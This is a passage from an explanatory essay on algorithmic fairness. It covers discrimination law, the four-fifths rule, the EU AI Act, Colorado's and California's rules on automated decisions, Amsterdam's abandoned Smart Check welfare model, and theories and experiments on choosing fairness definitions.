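Comparing groups can also distract from whether a system works at all. Hiring software that scored candidates at random would pass an audit for demographic parity and equalized odds. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether it predicts job performance. Journalists tested one product that rates candidates from videos and found that adding a bookshelf to the background greatly raised a candidate's score.

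Narayanan concludes that asking whether an algorithm is fair is "effectively a category error", because justice depends on the whole institution that uses the algorithm. This argument is persuasive for detention and hiring software, where the practice itself may be unjustified. It is less persuasive for the hospital's care programme, because few people would object to giving very ill patients more help. The fault was that the hospital passed over sicker Black patients for healthier white ones, and researchers found this fault by comparing the two groups.

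## How law handles fairness without one definition

Under discrimination law in the United States and the European Union, a court works through a series of questions about a decision. Comparing groups usually answers only the first question, and the law does not choose between the statistical definitions of fairness.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that refuses to hire a woman because of her gender. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The paper's example is a company that hires only people over 180 cm tall, which excludes far more women than men.

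American lawyers call direct discrimination "disparate treatment" and indirect discrimination "disparate impact". The terms do not match exactly, because disparate treatment usually requires an intention to discriminate and direct discrimination in Europe does not.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to a warehouse with the height rule, and that 40 of the men and 2 of the women are tall enough. A claim of indirect discrimination has three steps:

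1. Disparity. A rejected woman shows that the rule excludes 98 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men.
2. Justification. The employer answers that staff have to reach high shelves.
3. Alternative. The court considers whether something less harmful, such as a stepladder, would serve the same purpose.

In American employment law, the employer has to prove that a challenged hiring rule is related to the job and necessary for the business. A rejected applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. In EU law, the employer also has to prove that no less harmful means would work. This difference matters more for predictive models than for simpler hiring rules, because finding an alternative model requires training and testing other models, and a rejected applicant rarely has the data to do that.

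The first step compares selection rates, much as demographic parity does. Unequal rates alone do not decide the case, because the employer can respond that the rule selects people who can do the job. Technical mitigation is most useful at the third step, where developers can look for a model that predicts about as well and excludes fewer women.

Some technical fixes may be illegal. Since 1991, American law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. Hardt and colleagues' method, which can give each group its own threshold, is therefore risky in American hiring even when it reduces a disparity.

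### The four-fifths rule

American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step in 1978. They would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a disparate impact. Four invented employers show how it works:

| Employer | Men hired | Women hired | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
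| Second | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Third | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 |
| Fourth | 96 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 0.88 |

The first two employers fall below 0.8, and the other two are above it. But the second would reach 0.8 by hiring one more woman, so its low ratio could easily be chance. The third has so many applicants that its gap of eight percentage points would almost never arise by chance, even though its ratio is above 0.8. The fourth is also above 0.8, but it rejects women four times as often as men.

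The agencies' guidelines allow for some of this. Under them, a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, and a smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

The ratio alone does not establish whether an employer discriminated. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 can still justify its selection rule, and one with a ratio above 0.8 may still have discriminated. The ratio also does not measure who could do the job. A vendor that tunes its hiring software until the ratio reaches 0.81 has made an investigation less likely, but it has not shown that the software is related to the job or that no better alternative exists.

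### Why European law resists automation

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that this is deliberate. The legislation is very general, and judges decide case by case which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with and what evidence to admit. The legally acceptable disparity depends on the type of harm, whether it falls on a minority, and whether it reflects a wider injustice in that country. The paper calls this approach contextual equality.

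They conclude that nobody can fully automate such a test. A developer who writes a metric and a threshold into software makes choices that the law leaves to judges, and makes them before anyone knows the facts of the case.

Wachter and her co-authors also describe the drawbacks of this flexibility. Courts have used contradictory tests, and protection varies across Europe. A company that wants to discriminate can pick whichever metric makes it look best. The law has also relied on people noticing that something is wrong. Anyone can see that a height rule is likely to exclude women, but if an algorithm never shows someone a job advertisement, they may not know the job existed.

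Their remedy is to standardise the evidence and leave its interpretation to the courts. The statistic they propose is conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose that a company hires for a warehouse and an office:

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of those accepted | Women's share of those rejected |
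| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 200 of 400 | 50 of 100 | 20% | 20% |
| Office | 20 of 100 | 80 of 400 | 80% | 80% |
| Whole company | 220 of 500 | 130 of 500 | 37% | 57% |

Across the company, women make up 57 percent of the people rejected and only 37 percent of those accepted, but within each job there is no disparity. The pattern and the difficulty are the same as in Berkeley's admissions. Someone has to decide whether it is legitimate to hold the job applied for fixed. Wachter and colleagues' statistic standardises how disparity is calculated, but they leave that decision to the judge.

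Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tested both demographic parity and the conditional statistic. Using a fairness constraint, they trained models on the COMPAS records, a dataset on incomes and a dataset on law students. The constraint performed differently on each dataset, and they concluded that a decision made with such a model can be legally fair depending on the case and its justification. This supports the contextual view only weakly. All three datasets are American and no court ruled on any of the models, so the experiment didn't test whether a European judge would accept the metrics.

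The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties that apply even if nobody brings a claim. They cover "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Providers of these systems must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Where strictly necessary, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this, because comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them. The Act does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups.

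Under the Act as passed, these duties apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The duties already apply unless the EU adopted a delay before the August date.

### Federal policy in the United States

The American government has cut back its enforcement of the rules against disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give this enforcement low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints about employers, decided to close its remaining disparate impact cases. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

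Trump argued in his order that fear of liability pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforce by race, and that this is itself unequal treatment. The argument has some force when an employer adjusts its hiring just to stay above 0.8. But the law does not require equal rates, and an employer with a good reason for its rule can keep it. Without disparate impact law, a rejected applicant could not challenge a height requirement that served no purpose.

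An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. But they have lost the help of a federal agency with the power to demand a company's records, which matters most when the company's software is secret.

### Colorado's first act and the xAI lawsuit

According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), Colorado's act of May 2024 was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, to run risk management programmes and to assess the impact of their systems every year. It applied to decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education and finance.

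The act never took effect. Industry opposed it, Governor Jared Polis had reservations, and the state postponed its start from February to June 2026. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, arguing among other things that it violated freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27.

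In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, the Trump administration warned that Colorado's act might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. But the act required only reasonable care against unlawful discrimination. The warning would be a fair objection to a law that required demographic parity.

### What replaced the duty to prevent discrimination

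On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company that uses such technology has four main duties:

- It must notify people that it uses the technology.
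- Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language.
- It must tell people who ask how to get and correct the personal data it used.
- It must offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The statute keeps the 2024 act's provisions for explanation, correction and human appeal, but drops its duties to prevent discrimination, test for it and assess a system's impact.

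Discrimination remains illegal. The new act confirms that a developer or a user of the technology can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and that complying with the act is no defence. A court must divide the fault between them. In most cases, a contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is void, so a vendor usually cannot pass the risk to its customers. The title of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) fairly describes the rules on liability, but the state did retreat on prevention. The first act required a company to look for discrimination in advance, whereas now someone else has to suspect and prove it.

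Most of the act would also not apply to two systems that shaped the debate over algorithmic fairness. Its list of covered decisions does not include bail or sentencing, where courts used COMPAS. Hospitals are exempt from most of the act, so a hospital that ranked patients by predicted cost would usually only have to give them a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. This requirement doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee's time.

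### What the draft rules add

The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out on August 11. The statute requires a description of the decision, and the draft also requires the principal reasons for it. A company could not just cite its "internal standards", but it could cite an applicant's credit score and length of employment. If a landlord doubled someone's deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100, the landlord would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A company that could not explain how the system influenced the decision would be breaking the law.

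The draft also requires that, where feasible, the human reviewer be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer may not use automated decision technology in the review and must give reasons specific to the evidence. To decide whether a review is commercially reasonable, the company weighs the harm, the cost and its own size, among other things. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable.

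Two of its examples show how much a review would cover. In one, a landlord's system predicts that a tenant will not pay her rent, partly because of rule violations that an investigation had cleared her of. The reviewer has to consider her evidence, because the system never had it. In the other, a shop refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer may stop after finding that the system worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the cutoff. Nobody has to consider whether the cutoff is fair, or whether it excludes one group more than another.

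The refused applicant would not learn that from the disclosure either, because it would cover her own score and data but not how often the shop refuses other people of her race or sex. The August draft lets a company publish how common each result is, but does not require it to do so or to break the figures down by group. Wachter and colleagues feared that people would not know a system had assessed them. She would know, but she would still lack the evidence for the first step of an indirect discrimination claim.

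### Objections from both sides

The department revised the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The revised draft presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. Crenshaw also objects that it gives companies less reason to pay for human review.

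The objection is partly right, since agreement alone does not show influence. But the company, not the applicant, has the evidence of how its staff decided. The draft lets a company rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information, and a careful company should be able to do so.

The Chamber also wants companies to disclose the categories of their data sources, such as "public records", instead of naming each source. Crenshaw argues that tracing every source may be impossible for a large company and could expose trade secrets. But a person who learns only that an error came from public records does not know which court to ask for a correction. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months to comply. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and he pointed out that this offer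 does not bind it. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, technology and banking groups also complained about the timetable and conflicts with existing laws.

Civil society groups thought the rules were too weak. In a joint comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called them a positive step, but Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

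The lawsuit may still delay the new act, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended. But on November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave January 1 as the compliance date in *A view from DC*.

California's rules on automated decisions start the same day. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement, so they cover fewer systems than Colorado's act. A business they cover must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. A system used only to assess how well applicants would perform is exempt if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Unlike Colorado's new act, California's rules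 therefore give employers that want the exemption a reason to test their software for discrimination.

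## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Neither the EU's AI Act nor Colorado's new law specifies which definition of fairness an organisation should use. Amsterdam had to choose one for Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected the bias it found and consulted welfare recipients. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was biased in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned it.

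Officials began designing Smart Check in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). That year, the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

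Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says Amsterdam aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since people must repay any benefits they were overpaid. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### The model and its data

Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening and flag fewer people, with errors in a larger share of the flagged cases.

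*Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes three steps that followed a flag. One employee checked whether the application was really worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

The model used 15 data points, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

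The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, warned that the model could learn any bias in the caseworkers' past decisions. The past investigations were also unlike ordinary applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, staff had labelled more than half of the investigations "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

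### Choosing a definition

Amsterdam officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so they decided that each group should have the same false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. (The false positive rate divides by only those who did not need investigating.) They also considered comparing the share of flags that were wrong, which amounts to predictive parity, but thought this focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

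*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its developers, agrees with *Aequitas* that auditors should examine false positives when a flag harms people. It notes that the false positive share is useful when nobody knows which unflagged people should have been flagged. The handbook's formula for this share is correct, but its formula for equalized odds is actually the one for positive predictive value. A developer who used the equalized odds formula would therefore check Northpointe's standard while believing it was ProPublica's.

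### What welfare recipients objected to

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan to it in late 2021.

In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop because the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens". Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), published on the city's research platform under the project's Dutch name, credits the council with valuable input. As Openresearch.amsterdam summarises them, the council had three objections:

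- Treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 percent.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

Officials responded by removing age and some other variables, and they took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. This dealt with much of the first objection, but they went ahead although the council had asked them to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the full council would never have supported the project. He said there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members feared another scandal. That fear was reasonable after the childcare scandal, and pointing to it does not answer the argument about proportionality.

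The elected city council had little say either. Its members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

### The first tests

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

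Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, published more detailed figures for the original model. The base rates in the last row follow from the other figures:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

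The pattern is the same as in the COMPAS dispute. People without Dutch nationality did worse on the first three measures, but the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch nationals.

When base rates differ this much, the city's measure can show a gap between groups even if applicants are selected at random. If the city had ignored the model and investigated a random fifth of each group, it would have wrongly investigated 10.6 percent of the Dutch applicants and 8.1 percent of the others, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants had nothing wrong with their applications. By the city's measure, this lottery would be about 31 percent more likely to wrongly select Dutch people. Equalising the false positive share does spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups, as officials wanted. But a gap in that share does not prove that the model is harder on honest people in one group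 than in the other.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which governments rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the data

The team expected the city to cancel the project if they could not correct the model's bias, so they reweighted the training data. Cases worth investigating counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one.

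By the city's measure, the reweighting worked. The false positive shares became almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, whom the original model was more likely to flag wrongly, fared even worse compared with other people after the reweighting. Nationality was not an input to the model, so the new weights could work only by changing how it scored the 15 data points, which affected everyone, including parents. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

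The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially. This was to be expected, because flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often, and the model now had to flag weaker cases among them. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the point when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

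Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that the reweighted model might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Investigations now had real consequences for the people flagged. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Both biases were in the opposite direction to those in the first test and the same direction as the caseworkers' bias.

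The model also failed to reduce the workload. According to the Pulitzer Center, it flagged more applicants than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying those who needed investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam, however, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures for this, whereas the journalists based their account on results for each group. The journalists also relied on the city, because privacy law prevented officials from sharing individual records. Officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals.

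The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because sources disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot's results can be compared only with caseworkers' earlier results on different applicants.

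### Why the bias could change direction

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. One of several plausible explanations is that the city corrected for a difference that was smaller among live applicants. Suppose a model wrongly flags 14 percent of Dutch people and 18 percent of others in testing, and reweighting brings both rates to 16 percent. If the uncorrected model would have wrongly flagged 14 percent of Dutch people and 15 percent of others in the pilot, the same two-point changes would produce rates of 16 and 13 percent, a bias against Dutch people.

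A difference of this kind is likely because the training data covered only people officials had already chosen to investigate. If caseworkers sent women to investigators on weaker grounds than men, the investigated women would more often turn out to have done nothing wrong. A model trained on those cases could learn to treat traits common among women as signs of a sound application. That would explain why the first model was biased against men even though caseworkers were biased against women. But the same traits might predict much less among all applicants, most of whom caseworkers would not have suspected.

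Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men, then wrongly flagging 22 percent more women would mean flagging about 98. A gap at least that large would occur about 15 percent of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. The real numbers may have been stronger or weaker evidence of a difference.

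A model trained on cases of which more than half deserved investigation will tend to score new cases too high if few of them do, which would help explain the extra workload. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold above 0.56, but finds the change in the direction of the bias harder to explain.

### Why the city stopped

De Koning and others on the team wanted about twelve more months to refine the model, though de Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that the model was useful or necessary enough to justify that risk.

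Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because he could not be sure it would not discriminate. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

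The model's errors fell unevenly on different groups, it flagged too many people, and it was no more accurate than caseworkers. More time might have fixed some of these statistical failures. For example, the team could have raised the threshold or trained the model on a random sample of applications instead of past investigations. The pilot shows that a city can choose a fairness measure, publish its model, consult experts and pass its own bias test, and still get a biased result with real applicants, but one short pilot cannot show that no city could build a fair welfare model.

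The dispute over principle would have continued even if the pilot had succeeded. Equal false positive shares would not have given citizens democratic control over the project, and de Zwart doubted that a government should be allowed to use data on people's past behaviour to predict what they will do next. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The objection about proportionality is partly statistical, because a more accurate model would lead to fewer investigations of honest people, but someone still has to decide how many wrongful investigations are acceptable for each error found.

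The Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism has since taken a position close to the Participation Council's. In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), it called on the government to stop its current uses of data-driven profiling and recommended checking people at random or checking everyone. The commission treats profiling as a moral and political choice that officials often present as a technical one. Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee responsible, said in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that research finds random sampling at least as effective as profiling.

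Amsterdam's pilot cannot test that claim because the city compared Smart Check with caseworkers, not with random checks. Random checks give everyone the same chance of being investigated, but if only 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 checks will find no fraud. Checking everyone is even more intrusive. Until 2007, the city visited every applicant's home. Harry Bodaar, one of its policy advisers, said Smart Check was meant to limit checks to people who needed them.

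### The caseworkers' bias

After cancelling Smart Check, Amsterdam returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". He pointed out that many of de Zwart's concerns about hidden and overlapping biases also apply to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

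Amsterdam cancelled the model partly because the city had promised to improve on its caseworkers, and the model had not done so. But the comparison with caseworkers weakens any argument that cancelling the model protected applicants from discrimination. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

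## Settling fairness through reasons, participation and appeal

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise officials to stop Smart Check, but nothing obliged them to listen. Discursive mitigation, which deals with unfairness through reasons and discussion, can give people more power than that. It includes five main procedures, which an organisation can combine:

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they decide | What binds the decision-maker |
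| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberation over the criterion | The organisation, its developers and the people the system will affect | What to predict, which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow | A veto, a vote or a promise to follow the result |
| Publication of reasons | The organisation, and anyone who reads and criticises the reasons | Whether the reasons justify the choice | Its own stated reasons, which critics can quote back |
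| Explanation | The organisation and the person affected | Whether to accept the decision or contest it | A legal duty to explain |
| Appeal | The person affected and a human reviewer | Whether one decision stands | The reviewer's power to overturn it |
| Revision or withdrawal | The organisation, and often a regulator, court or elected council | Whether to change or drop the system | Outside orders, or limits the organisation set in advance |

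Suppose a university uses a score to choose which students get hardship grants. Students, staff and donors first discuss what counts as hardship and which mistakes matter most. They agree that the system may miss at most 15 percent of students in need, both among students with children and among those without. The university publishes this limit and the reasons for it. A refused student learns which facts counted against her and can take further evidence to a staff member who can reverse the decision. The university checks the percentage missed in each group every year, and has promised to suspend the system if either is above 15 percent.

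Sahlgren (2023) argues in *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures* that a metric can guide the choice of a model only if people supply what the formula leaves out: which groups matter and why, how large a gap is acceptable, and what to do if two metrics conflict. Developers need roughly this much detail to use the result of a discussion. The university's developers could not test a model against a conclusion such as "The grants should be fair to parents."

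### Accepting a decision one disagrees with

The best-known theory of such procedures comes from health care. No health system can pay for every treatment, and reasonable people disagree about which patients should come first. Norman Daniels and James Sabin asked when a patient has good reason to accept a refusal as fair, even though she would have set the priorities differently. Their answer, called accountability for reasonableness, is that the process must meet four conditions. Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, applies them to algorithms:

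1. Publicity. The decision-maker publishes its priorities and the reasons for them.
2. Relevance. The reasons rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can justify to each other, accept as relevant.
3. Revision and appeal. People can challenge decisions, and the decision-maker can improve its policy in light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Regulation. Public regulation ensures that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

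Wong thinks choosing a fairness measure is like choosing which treatments to fund. Each measure serves some people's interests better than others', and no system can satisfy them all, but someone still has to decide. He extends the publicity condition by requiring organisations to explain in plain language who stands to gain and lose. He considers a company's use of an algorithm illegitimate if it cannot do that. He accepts that technical work should be enough where everybody already agrees on what fairness requires.

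The relevance condition has attracted the most criticism. Daniels and Sabin do not define "fair-minded" people but only compare them to footballers who accept the rules because the rules improve the game. Wong therefore turns to a stricter condition from the philosopher Gabriele Badano. It requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept, and so to choose the option most acceptable to the people who like it least.

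For example, a city checking 1,000 benefit claims could ask every claimant for a document, which takes each of them half an hour, or 500 hours in all. Or it could investigate 50 claimants for six hours each, which takes 300 hours. The second way takes less of claimants' time overall, but the 50 people investigated each lose six hours instead of half an hour. Badano's condition favours the first way, because it does not let a general gain in efficiency override their objections. Taken strictly, it would still favour the first way if there were a million claimants and the city needed to investigate only 50, which seems extreme. The condition is more convincing as a demand that officials answer the people who lose most than as a formula for choosing between policies.

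In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) starts with what an organisation owes one person. If a bank's system refuses someone a loan, the bank must justify the decision to her, and it may face a sanction if she finds the justification inadequate. But she and the bank may disagree about what counts as adequate. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, while an applicant whose standards always prevail can reject even an accurate and responsible system.

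Binns's solution is public reason, the idea that people who exercise power over others must justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept. A bank could not defend its automated decisions by appealing to divine providence, for example. The test also limits complaints, so someone whose religion used to win him favours from landlords could not object that a new scoring system had ended them.

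One objection is that discrimination law already applies such principles. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee everything a system might do, and that having to justify a particular system makes its owner state its aims and limits. Another objection is that nobody may be able to explain how a complex model reached its result. Binns answers that many systems use simpler models, and that people may decide that an organisation has failed to justify a decision if all it can say is that a neural network produced it.

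Public reason rules out some justifications, but it does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because a reasonable person could accept either ProPublica's standard or Northpointe's. An official could also apply Binns's test without consulting the people affected, and get it wrong because they had no chance to object. Wong's conditions make it harder to leave those people out.

Neither theory guarantees a fair result. Daniels and Sabin hold that where people share no standard for judging the outcome, a fair process determines which outcomes count as fair. But a committee of patients and doctors could have agreed in good faith to rank patients by predicted cost, and the hospital would still have passed over sicker Black patients. The third condition matters so much because the committee would have had good reason to change its mind once it saw the figures on illness.

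### Which definition do people prefer?

If nearly everyone preferred the same definition, an organisation could adopt it and avoid much of this discussion. Several experiments have tested whether people share such a preference.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 people online for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. Participants saw ten invented people with their race, sex and true outcome, and the predictions that two equally accurate algorithms made about them. They then said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After at most 20 such choices, a program estimated which of four criteria best matched each participant's answers:

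| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal share of all predictions that are wrong | 0% | 3% |
| Equal share of flags that are wrong | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had expected most people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. The result does not show that most people would choose demographic parity after thinking about it. The four criteria did not include equal false positive rates, which were central to ProPublica's complaint. An algorithm that wrongly flags more members of one group often flags more of them overall, so some people who cared about false positives may have looked like supporters of demographic parity. But when the researchers left out demographic parity and included other criteria, they could not match most participants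 to any of them, which counts against this explanation.

Demographic parity is also the easiest criterion to check, because it only requires counting flags. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites earlier findings that non-experts understand it better than competing measures. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), researchers tested how well non-experts understand such measures, and added pictures to their second study to make the rules clearer.

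Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the difficulty by calculating each disparity for participants and offering the criteria in a menu. In this version, 17 of 20 people matched demographic parity for crime, but only 9 of 20 did for cancer. The researchers considered their finding robust to the change, but the cancer result is too weak to support that, since 9 of 20 is not a majority and the sample is tiny.

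In a separate survey, they asked people to choose between three algorithms:

| | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 89% | 99% |
| Second | 90% | 92% |
| Third | 86% | 86% |

People gave more weight to overall accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were higher, as with cancer compared with flu. The third algorithm is a case of levelling down, because it is the worst of the three for both sexes. Someone who cared most about women would choose the second, even though it does not treat the sexes equally.

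*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments on loans that compared three rules for treating individuals. People tended to prefer the rule that makes an applicant's chance of approval proportional to the chance that she is the best choice. An applicant with a 70 percent chance of being the better of two borrowers would get the loan 70 percent of the time. The researchers call this "calibrated fairness", but it is a rule for sharing out loans, so its popularity is not evidence for Northpointe's standard. The results also showed support for affirmative action.

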